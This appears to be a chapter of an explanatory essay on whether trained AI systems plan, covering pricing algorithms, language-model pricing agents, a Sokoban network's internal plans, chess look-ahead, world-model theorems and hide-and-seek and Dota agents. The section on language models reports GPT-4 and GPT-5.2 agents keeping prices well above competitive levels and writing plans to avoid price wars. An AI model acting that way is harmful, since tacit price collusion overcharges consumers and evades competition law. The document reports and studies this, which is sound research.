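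An algorithm can carry out this strategy by following a table with the rule "answer a low price with a low price", without computing either sum. The table needs one entry for when both prices were high last time and another for everything else. Q-learning does estimate such totals during training, but afterward the algorithm only has to look up its price in the finished table.

The forced price cut shows that each firm's price depends on the prices it observes, and that undercutting this particular rival is unprofitable. It doesn't show that either program represents a future price war. Calvano and colleagues come close to claiming that one does when they write that the cheating firm must be anticipating its punishment, because it keeps its price low before the rival has reacted. But this behavior requires only a low price in the table's entry for the case where the firm charged 1.47 and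 its rival charged 1.78.

They also paired each trained algorithm with a new opponent, turned off random pricing and let it keep learning. Δ fell from 85% to about 20%, so the high prices had depended on conventions specific to each pair. Δ then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. The algorithms can adapt to a new rival, but only because they are still updating their tables.

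### Punishment, or a reaction to anything unusual?

If low prices are a punishment for undercutting, they shouldn't follow when a firm raises its price. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises also set off price wars. Some of their algorithms settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised departures from them. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour is possible in equilibrium, but it would be strange behaviour for a cartel. A test that forces price cuts therefore also needs to force price rises as a control.

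Calvano and colleagues report that the algorithms punish any move away from the settled prices, but their original results also suggest that some of this "punishment" may be left over from early training. Their figures imply that the other firm mostly replied to a price cut with a price between about 1.50 and 1.60, almost regardless of the starting price or the size of the cut. That is close to 1.58, which den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, calculate to be the best price against a rival that chooses at random. Both algorithms chose mostly at random early in training, so the replies may have been learned then and kept in parts of the table that the algorithms rarely used afterwards. This can't be the full explanation, because it doesn't account for the gradual climb back to high prices. Even if a low price is left over from early training, it still deters undercutting.

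Den Boer and colleagues criticize the original paper more broadly. They limited firms to two prices, the competitive price and the monopoly price, which leaves only 16 possible strategies for each firm and lets them check every pair. Two strategies can sustain high prices in equilibrium, and one is the permanent price war from the example above. The other, called win-stay lose-shift, charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time and the low price if they differed. After one firm undercuts, both charge the low price once and then return to the high one. In this market, a single round of low prices is enough to deter undercutting, because undercutting gains a firm 0.030 and the low round costs it 0.115.

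In 1,000 simulations by den Boer and colleagues, 41% ended with both firms using win-stay lose-shift, 2.4% with the threat of a permanent price war, and 3.6% with both always charging the low price. The remaining 53% ended in pairs of strategies that weren't in equilibrium, although prices could still be high. They also report that non-collusive strategies can produce the price pattern that Calvano and colleagues interpret as punishment.

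They trace the slow training to the random pricing. Punishing a rival that sets prices at random is pointless, since it won't change what the rival does next, so collusive strategies become stable only after the randomness has died down. Making it die down sooner doesn't solve the problem:

| *β*, the speed at which random pricing fades | Periods until win-stay lose-shift becomes stable | Runs ending in either collusive strategy |
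|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |

The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the result requires both firms to use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule tested did better. Other results also depend on the set-up. When Asker, Fershtman and Pakes let algorithms learn from what other prices would have earned, as well as from the price they charged, prices became competitive. Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, in which firms take turns setting prices, found collusive equilibria when there were few prices to choose from. With more prices, the algorithms increasingly settled into cycles, though prices were still above the competitive level.

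In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes that the difference comes from how the algorithms explore. They argue that algorithms that explore at random, as theirs did, learn genuinely collusive strategies. Lambin disagrees, arguing from theoretical models that prices rise because the algorithms are learning at the same time, and that the apparent punishments are spurious.

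More recent work makes it less likely that the original findings were peculiar to one program, though it doesn't settle the matter. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) used a more general set-up and reached much the same conclusions about market outcomes. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), Q-learning algorithms again learned to punish price cuts, and the most successful ones used win-stay lose-shift. When people played against the algorithms, results varied a lot because people chose different strategies.

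Looking at what an algorithm observes won't resolve the dispute either. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) showed that algorithms can learn reward–punishment schemes that don't depend on the rival's actions. Such an algorithm punishes itself by following its own price cut with a run of low prices. So if only the cheating firm's prices fall after the forced cut in an experiment, the pattern isn't retaliation.

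The critics have a strong case that these simulations are a poor guide to real markets, where firms can't wait a million periods for an algorithm to learn. Their claim that nothing strategic happens is weaker, since prices stay low when the algorithms can't see past prices. The dispute matters little for judging agency, because it is about why the table contains the entries it does, and on either account the algorithm sets a firm's price by looking up an entry.

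### Language models that write down their pricing plans

A language model needs no long training in a particular market, and it can be asked to explain itself. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, a paper that they revised in August 2026, put GPT-4 in charge of each firm in the same simulated market. In every period, each model received:

- instructions that made long-run profit the top priority;
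- the cost of a unit, and a price above which nobody would buy;
- both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, with its own sales and profits;
- two text files, one for plans and one for insights, that it had written in the previous period.

The model then wrote down its observations, rewrote both files and set a price. The instructions never mentioned collusion or price wars, or that the models were competing against another program. Each run lasted 300 periods, and there were 21 runs for each of two versions of the instructions.

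The two versions of the prompt differed by a few lines. One repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the other encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were substantially higher with the profit wording, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The sentence about selling more didn't tell the models anything new, since the model given either version and asked whether a lower price would sell more answered yes 20 times out of 20. The wording instead changed what the models concentrated on when setting prices.

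Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-wording experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods. Sales, and therefore profits, are multiplied by 100. The last column shows Calvano and colleagues' measure, calculated from the average profits.

| Pricing | Price | Profit per firm | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0% |
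| GPT-4, undercutting wording | 1.69 | 28.6 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting wording, earlier profit preferred | 1.69 | 28.3 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.8 | 100% |

So the tendency has persisted through two years of progress, although GPT-5.2 earned less from it than GPT-4 had with the same wording. The third row comes from a version that told the models to prefer profit sooner rather than later. This made almost no difference, whereas lowering the discount factor had made Q-learning algorithms compete. The models may still have been thinking ahead, because the instruction gave no discount factor, and in the example with profits of 10, 15 and 5, a firm has to discount the future very heavily before undercutting is more profitable.

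The written plans add evidence about the process behind the prices. Fish and colleagues split them into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of those 221 came from models with the profit wording. These models also reacted more to rivals' price cuts, lowering their own prices in the next period by an average of about 0.10 for each cut of 1, compared with 0.02 for models with the undercutting wording.

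Fish and colleagues describe this as consistent with reward and punishment, but it is a correlation, and the response is much milder than that of the Q-learning algorithms. Two models that drifted towards the same price for separate reasons would also produce a positive figure. Because the simulation can restart from any period, an experimenter could force one model to cut its price and compare the rival's next moves with those in the original run.

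The researchers tested the plans by restarting finished runs from an early period. They replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and let the model choose again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 5% of the monopoly markup over cost. Over 4,032 trials with sentences that recommended undercutting, prices were 0.038 lower.

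The experimenters also erased the model's insights each time, which could have changed the price by itself. But they did this in both experiments and the prices moved in opposite directions, so the content of the sentences must have mattered. Causal interventions like this are rarely possible with people. This one shows that what the model writes in its plan affects what it does next, at least a little, though whether a model's written reasoning reflects the actual cause of its behaviour is a larger problem.

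This isn't strong evidence of planning, because the implanted sentences gave general advice, such as avoiding drastic price drops, rather than a series of future steps. A model trained to follow instructions might well follow any sensible advice it finds in a file labelled as its own plans. The plans also mattered less than their name suggests. In a separate test with a single firm, the model found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with both files, in 11 without its plans, in 12 without its insights, and in only six without either. Either record of its earlier thinking therefore worked about as well as both together.

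Still, a model that writes "avoid undercutting, because it could start a price war" has at least stated a possible action and its consequence, and changing those words changes the price it sets. A Q-learning table contains nothing equivalent to that sentence. Similar results are appearing in other kinds of markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models with lasting memory decided how much of several goods to produce, and divided the markets between them without communicating directly.

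### Agreement and parallel conduct

Competition law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it is much more lenient towards firms that merely watch and match one another. Firms whose separate programs learn to keep prices high may therefore break no law, though they very likely would if they had agreed to install the programs for that purpose. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, forbids firms to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce others into adopting the algorithm's prices, so high prices alone don't violate it. The dispute over Q-learning is therefore partly a legal one. Den Boer and colleagues think that the synchronisation it needs would itself suggest an explicit cartel agreement, whereas *Beyond Human Intervention* argues that firms don't need to agree on algorithms or settings, and that this is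 a direct problem for existing regulation. Either way, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies in May 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

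## A Sokoban network that plans without a planning module

Model-free training, which produced the pricing tables, can also produce a network that plans routes dozens of moves ahead. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Researchers have examined its internal activity closely enough to explain roughly how it forms a plan.

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square further. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. Pushing a box onto the nearest target gives an immediate reward, but it may block the only way through for another box. The player can't undo such a mistake, so it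 helps to look ahead before pushing the first box.

### Behaviour that suggests planning

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network. It has three recurrent layers, which run three times for every move, so each decision takes nine rounds of computation. Its internal state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square. Each round updates a square's numbers from its own and its neighbours' previous numbers, using the same rule for every square. Nobody gave the network the rules of the game, a simulator or a search procedure.

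Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by its effects. A network could learn to imitate a planning algorithm almost perfectly, they argued, and it would be odd to deny that it plans just because of how it works inside. They looked for three effects:

- Generalisation. The network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network whose designers had built it around explicit simulation of future steps. When the levels had seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5%.
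- Learning from few examples. After training on 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. For a smaller network of the same type, the gap was 33.5 points.
- Use of extra time. When the experimenters made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, its performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5%.

Success alone is weak evidence of planning. To find harder levels, Guez and colleagues trained a small version of the network and erased its memory at every step. It still solved about 95% of the easy levels, according to the paper's appendix. Most easy Sokoban levels therefore don't require a plan that lasts from one move to the next. The medium-difficulty levels are ones that this network failed ten times.

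The gain from extra time is harder to explain without planning. The board doesn't change while the network waits, so any improvement must come from further internal computation. But that computation might only refine the network's estimate of the best next move, without representing any later moves.

### Future moves in the network's activity

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and used linear probes to look for a plan. A linear probe multiplies the network's internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer. For every square of the board, their main probe predicted which way a box would next move from there, if at all.

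The probe's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted moves that are right with the share of actual moves that the probe finds, was 86.4 out of 100. It also predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, whereas half the training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. During the first few steps of a level, the predicted routes became longer and more accurate.

This helps explain the benefit of waiting. On the levels that the network solved only with six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. With more time, it avoided a quick reward that would have kept it from solving the level.

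The network also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step costs it 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and several of their results suggest that it buys time for computation:

- Most of these cycles started within the first five steps of a level.
- The plan was worse at the start of a cycle than at the same time step in other episodes, with an F1 score of 51 against 68. It then improved about 60% faster than outside cycles.
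- Making the network wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles.
- When the experimenters replaced a cycle with a wait of the same length, the network then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the network with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving. The network then waited instead of walking in circles, and the total time it spent waiting and circling stayed about the same. They describe the pacing as deliberate, but it doesn't require the network to represent its own need for time. Finishing a level earns 10 points and six wasted steps lose only 0.6, so training would favour any rule that keeps the player moving harmlessly until the network has settled on a route.

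### Finding a plan and then changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They tested another copy of the network against this definition in three steps.

Bush and colleagues began by training probes on the network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe had five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, so they had just 160 weights and little capacity to compute a route themselves. As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe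 on the board instead, and it did far worse. Giving the probe the surrounding squares' activity as well barely improved its predictions, so the network stores each future move at the square where the move will happen.

To watch plans form, the researchers made the network wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds through its layers, and read its plan after each round. On average, the plans became more accurate. In individual levels, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard planning algorithm that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These examples were hand-picked, so they are weaker evidence than the rest. A changing route may show that the network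 evaluated it, or only that a signal had not settled yet.

The third step was to change the plan. Bush and colleagues built levels that could be solved by a short route or a long one, either for the player or for one of the boxes. They made 25 levels of each kind and turned each into eight by rotating and mirroring it. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. A probe uses a pattern of 32 weights for each answer, and adding that pattern to a square's activity pushes the network towards that answer. They added the "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random patterns of similar size.

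| Layer | Player takes the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern | Box takes the long way: probe's pattern | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route weakens the plan there. The probes' patterns still worked much more often, especially for the player's route. In the paper's examples, the plan that the probes decoded from the rest of the board also switched to the long route after the change, which suggests that the network had replanned around the altered squares.

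However, the experimenters had to add the "never" pattern at every step. In Taufeeque and colleagues' own interventions, the network usually went back to a better plan once they stopped interfering. A system that revises its plans should do this, because the board still shows that the short way is open.

The order of developments during training adds some support. Bush and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout early training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra time only after its plans could be decoded well with the probes.

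### Why a probe alone is weak evidence

As with the landmark-covering agents, a probe's accurate predictions don't show that the network uses the information. To test this, an experimenter has to change the representation the probe finds and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues did this in ordinary difficult levels instead of specially built ones, using a more precise method than adding a whole pattern. If *h* is the list of internal numbers and *p* the probe's weights for an answer, the probe's score for that answer is *h*·*p*, the sum of each number times its weight. They made the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level *α*:

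*h*′ = *h* + *p* × max(0, *α* − *h*·*p*) / |*p*|²

Suppose there are only two internal numbers, *h* = (1, 0), and the weights are *p* = (3, 4). The score is 3 and |*p*|² is 25. To reach a score of 13, the experimenter adds 10/25 of (3, 4), which gives *h*′ = (2.2, 1.6). The new score is 6.6 + 6.4 = 13. If the score is already at least 13, the experimenter leaves *h* unchanged.

The next table compares how well each probe predicted the future with how often changing its prediction changed the player's action to match. The last column counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without an obviously fatal move.

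| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Interventions that worked | At least one alternative worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of player moves | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The second and third probes predict fairly well, but changing their predictions has almost no effect on the network's behavior. From the F1 scores alone, a reader would have concluded that the network uses all of these quantities to choose its moves.

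At least one of these failures came partly from the probe, though. Later work by some of the same researchers showed that the player-direction probe had relied partly on internal numbers that correlate with the plan but don't control it.

### How the network builds a route

The later work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), inspected the network's 96 "channels" one by one instead of using probes. Each channel holds one number for each square of the board. In many channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. Changing the channels for the player's moves redirected the player in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the earlier probe. The 53% figure probably understates these channels' role, because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments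 when it was.

The researchers classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. When they stopped these channels from storing anything between moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the plan channels, so the plan channels matter more even when the number of channels is equal.

They could then trace how a route develops:

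1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the player switch on the neighbouring squares, which gives each route a first step.
2. Other weights copy a high value to the next square in the channel's direction. This extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker connections between channels allow turns, so a route turns mainly when it can't go straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along a route that has hit an obstacle and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.
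4. If two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

Some channels store moves for later. If one box has to move right across a square and a second box must later move down across it, a long-term channel holds the second move until the first is done. The network therefore represents the order of its moves to some extent, as well as their directions.

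The 2024 paper reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search, meaning that it does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 paper changes that answer, because it found competing routes and a mechanism that selects between them. The selection is crude, because a route's strength doesn't reflect its length, even though every step lowers the score. The network tends to choose short routes mostly because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the competing routes. Slowing the short route's growth would presumably make the network choose a longer one, and Taufeeque and colleagues did make it take the longer of two paths by exploiting this difference in timing.

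This is still a limited kind of deliberation, since the network chooses among possible routes according to whether they reach a target or hit a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a "mesa-optimizer", a term from AI safety research for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The label fits if something as simple as "boxes on targets", fixed in the weights, counts as a goal. The network can't adopt a different goal, so it is a real example of a frozen network that plans but would fail an outcome devaluation test, as the trained mouse did.

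The account is detailed but incomplete. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, and they studied only one trained network closely, though they found the same main components in four others. They understood the network well enough to make a prediction about a new situation. It had trained only on small boards, and on larger ones its long routes tended to fade. Making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

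### Looking ahead without memory

The Sokoban network has a memory, so it can build its plan over several moves, whereas a reactive policy has to do all its computation in a single pass through its layers. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. (2024) both report signs of internal plans in a Sokoban network with no memory, but the most detailed evidence on memoryless networks comes from chess.

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network by itself, after adjusting it to work from the current position alone. It plays very strongly even so. They picked 22,500 puzzles that it solves and that a weaker network fails. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and White then moves a rook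 to give checkmate. The first move makes sense only because of the third. (They count each player's turn as one move.)

To find where the network stores the information it needs, the researchers changed the board slightly so that the solution no longer worked, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the resulting activity for one square into a run on the original board. If this changed the network's choice, that square must have held something important. In the tenth layer, the square where the third move would land mattered far more than almost any other. Replacing its activity reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also measured the most sensitive of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move would land. The average effect there would lower 50% only to about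 37%.

They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. This connection is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting it to zero was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe identified the third move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

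These puzzles are unusual because Jenner and colleagues selected them to make look-ahead likely. The researchers tested only whether the network follows one line of play, not whether it compares several. The network also learned by imitating the output of an earlier version's search, so its training favoured look-ahead more than ordinary trial and error would.

Follow-up studies have extended and complicated the result. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though the probe's accuracy was low at that depth, and evidence that the network can consider more than one line. The results varied greatly between sets of puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works but is overridden. According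 to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A network may therefore look ahead and still play a move that its look-ahead doesn't support.

So even for trained networks, "reactive" describes only the inputs, not what the network computes from them. The chess network is as reactive as the simulated drones' networks, but it has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, while theirs have one hidden layer and about 3,000 parameters. Showing that a reactive network can't plan requires arguing from its size and structure or examining its activity.

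### When an agent must contain a model of its world

The Sokoban weights that carry a value from one square to the next form part of a model of the game, because they encode where a push will move a box. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve enough different goals must learn a model of its environment.

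By a world model they mean an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and always chooses the same action in the same circumstances.
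- It receives a goal as an input. Goals can be sequences of up to *n* steps, such as "reach the door, then press the button", or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate.

Anyone who can observe how the agent responds to different goals can then work out each *P* with an error of at most

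√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. In a simplified example, a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The agent succeeds if it rings a bell and the door then opens at most *k* times in 100 pulls, or if it flicks a switch and the door then opens more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the option more likely to succeed. If it flicks the switch when *k* is 80 and rings the bell when *k* is 95, the door probably opens between 80% and 95% of the time. By trying other values of *k*, the experimenter finds that the agent changes over at about 90, and learns from these choices alone that the door opens about 90% of the time.

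Longer goals give more precise estimates. With *P* = 0.9 and a failure rate of 10%, the formula limits the error to 0.14 for *n* = 11, 0.045 for *n* = 101 and 0.014 for *n* = 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it meets the standard for long enough goals. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities fairly well from agents that failed some goals completely, as long as those agents did well on average.

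The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. If an agent only wants the door to open on the next pull, and pulling the lever is its best option, it will pull whether the lever works 60% or 95% of the time, so its choice doesn't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues prove this in general by constructing an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal whatever the probability is.

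The theorem also doesn't cover agents with one fixed goal. Nobody can put either-or questions to Kamthan's drones, the pricing tables or the Sokoban network, because none of them accepts such a goal as input. Sokoban also breaks the theorem's first assumption, since the player can't get a box back out of a corner. The evidence that this network has a partial model comes from its weights, and the theorem neither predicts such a model nor rules it out.

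Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. A giant table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, and an experimenter could extract the same probabilities from it, even though choosing an action would require only a lookup. Interventions can test whether an agent uses its model, but Richens and colleagues warn that using them to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting it to respond sensibly to an intervention may already assume such a model. This matters less for Sokoban, where the interventions tested whether a plan controls the player's moves.

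The assumption that the agent sees everything is the hardest to satisfy outside simple games. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion holds without it. If so, the result would come closer to covering robots and software agents that accept varied instructions and see only part of their surroundings, but it wouldn't show whether they plan with what they have learned.

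## Hide-and-seek and Dota teams that use tools and roles without messages

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI published two systems whose teams look much more purposeful than a single player pushing boxes in Sokoban. In one, simulated agents playing hide-and-seek barricade themselves behind boxes and lock away the ramps that their opponents would use to get in. In the other, five copies of one network beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Unlike the smaller cases, these systems raise the questions of whether using a tool is evidence of foresight and how identical networks come to play different roles.

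### Boxes, ramps and six strategies

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and up to nine movable boxes. An episode lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers can't move for the first 40%, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, the hiders gain a point if they are all out of sight and lose a point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching objects.

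Each agent observes the positions and velocities of objects and other agents, but only those in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also has 30 range sensors around its body and a countdown of the preparation time. It can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object so that only its own team can unlock it. All the agents run the same recurrent network, each with its own memory, and they send no messages.

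The agents trained by playing against one another, so each new strategy on one side changed the problem for the other.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From the start |
| Building a shelter from boxes and locking it | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Climbing a ramp into the shelter | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Dragging the ramps to the edge and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million |
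| Riding a box to the shelter | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking every spare box as well | Hiders | Later still |

Elsewhere the paper gives 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of computing, as the time needed to reach the fourth strategy. Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to end the contest. Instead, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This works because the simulator lets an agent move itself while holding the box it is standing on.

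The strategies depended on variety in training. With one hider and one seeker, a fixed set of objects, fixed starting positions and no walls, only the first two strategies appeared.

Baker and colleagues also report that hiders divide up the work. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider during the preparation phase, and teams of three locked 36% more. These increases are weak evidence of a division of labour, since two hiders who each went to the nearest loose box would also lock more boxes than one hider.

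### Foresight or selection

Training can teach hiders to lock ramps even if no hider anticipates anything. The behaviour looks like foresight because the hider earns nothing at that moment, and the seekers who might climb the ramp have not yet moved. Once seekers had begun to climb ramps during training, hiders that happened to drag one away stayed hidden more often, and the algorithm made those actions more likely. It can connect an action with a distant reward because the discount factor is 0.998 per step, so a point earned 90 steps later still counts for 0.998⁹⁰ ≈ 0.84. The finished network may contain little more than the rule "while the countdown is running, take any ramp in view to the edge and lock it".

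Consistent with this account, hiders learned to lock the ramps only after seekers had learned to climb them, and then needed about 10 million episodes to do so. But this slowness comes from the training algorithm, so it doesn't show whether the trained hiders plan. The Sokoban network also learned slowly by trial and error, and it developed a mechanism for planning.

A better test would be to change what the objects do and observe the frozen network's first few episodes. An experimenter could take hiders from the fourth stage, which lock ramps but have not yet learned to lock every spare box, and make ramps too slippery to climb and boxes easy to climb. A longer preparation phase could let the hiders discover this by trying both and remember the result. A second group would get the same extra time with the old physics. If the first group soon began to lock boxes and leave ramps alone, its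 behaviour would depend on what the objects can do. If it kept locking ramps, the hiders might be following a fixed rule, or they might be planning with a model of ramps fixed in their weights during training.

Baker and colleagues did not run such a test, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. They did put trained agents into games with up to six hiders or four ramps, without further training, and the hiders' rewards fell only gradually. This shows that the agents could cope with different numbers of objects, but the objects kept their old functions.

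The researchers also changed the rules, but they trained agents under the new ones. In one version, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. The hiders instead pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this new use of boxes supports treating the training process as an agent, but it doesn't test whether the frozen network is one.

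### Mixed results on transfer tests

To measure what the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents that started from scratch and with agents first trained with rewards for exploring unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Predict how many boxes went left or right behind walls | Slightly worse than the explorers |
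| Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, reached slightly later |

The last row is surprising because hiders build shelters. Agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages, so whatever the later agents knew about boxes gave them little advantage when the purpose changed. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are tangled up with the rest of the network and hard to reuse. They had also reset the network's final layer before each task, which may have erased part of a skill.

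The hiders use tools, if a tool's purpose can be the goal that training rewarded. Their tool use is not by itself evidence that they represent that goal or chose the tool because of it. Software tools are different because a language model can read a description of what a tool is for.

### Five copies of one Dota player

In Dota 2, two teams of five fight over a map, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the champions, Team OG, two games to none in April 2019. The match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

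The five players are copies of one recurrent network with about 159 million parameters. Each copy has its own memory, and all five receive almost the same 16,000 or so numbers, because teammates in Dota share what they can see. Copies of a deterministic policy would then all act alike, as the two robots choosing between charging bays did. OpenAI's solution was to tell each copy which hero it controls:

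*a*ᵢ = *f*(*o*, hero *i*, *m*ᵢ)

Here *o* is the shared observation and *m*ᵢ is the copy's own memory. The formula leaves out the randomness in the choice of action and the few observations that differ between heroes. A single network can then learn one way of playing for a fragile healer and another for a strong fighter. Because it trains in both positions, the two ways of playing adapt to each other, so no copy has to negotiate its role or work out what its teammates will do.

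The reward also has to make it worthwhile to take a supporting role. Berner and colleagues mixed each hero's own reward *ρ*ᵢ with the team's average *ρ̄*, in a proportion *τ* that they called team spirit:

*r*ᵢ = (1 − *τ*)*ρ*ᵢ + *τρ̄*

Suppose a weak hero can collect gold worth 1 point, or leave it to a stronger teammate who would get 2 points from it. The team's average rises by 0.2 if the weak hero takes the gold and by 0.4 if the teammate does.

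- At *τ* = 0, taking the gold earns the weak hero 1 and leaving it earns 0.
- At *τ* = 1, taking it earns 0.2 and leaving it earns 0.4.
- The two choices are equal at *τ* ≈ 0.83, so a purely selfish learner on this reward becomes generous above that value.

During training, the researchers raised *τ* from 0.3 to 1, and the team came to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. The researchers didn't test whether the shared reward caused this. Their comparison of different *τ* values covered only early training, when lower values worked better.

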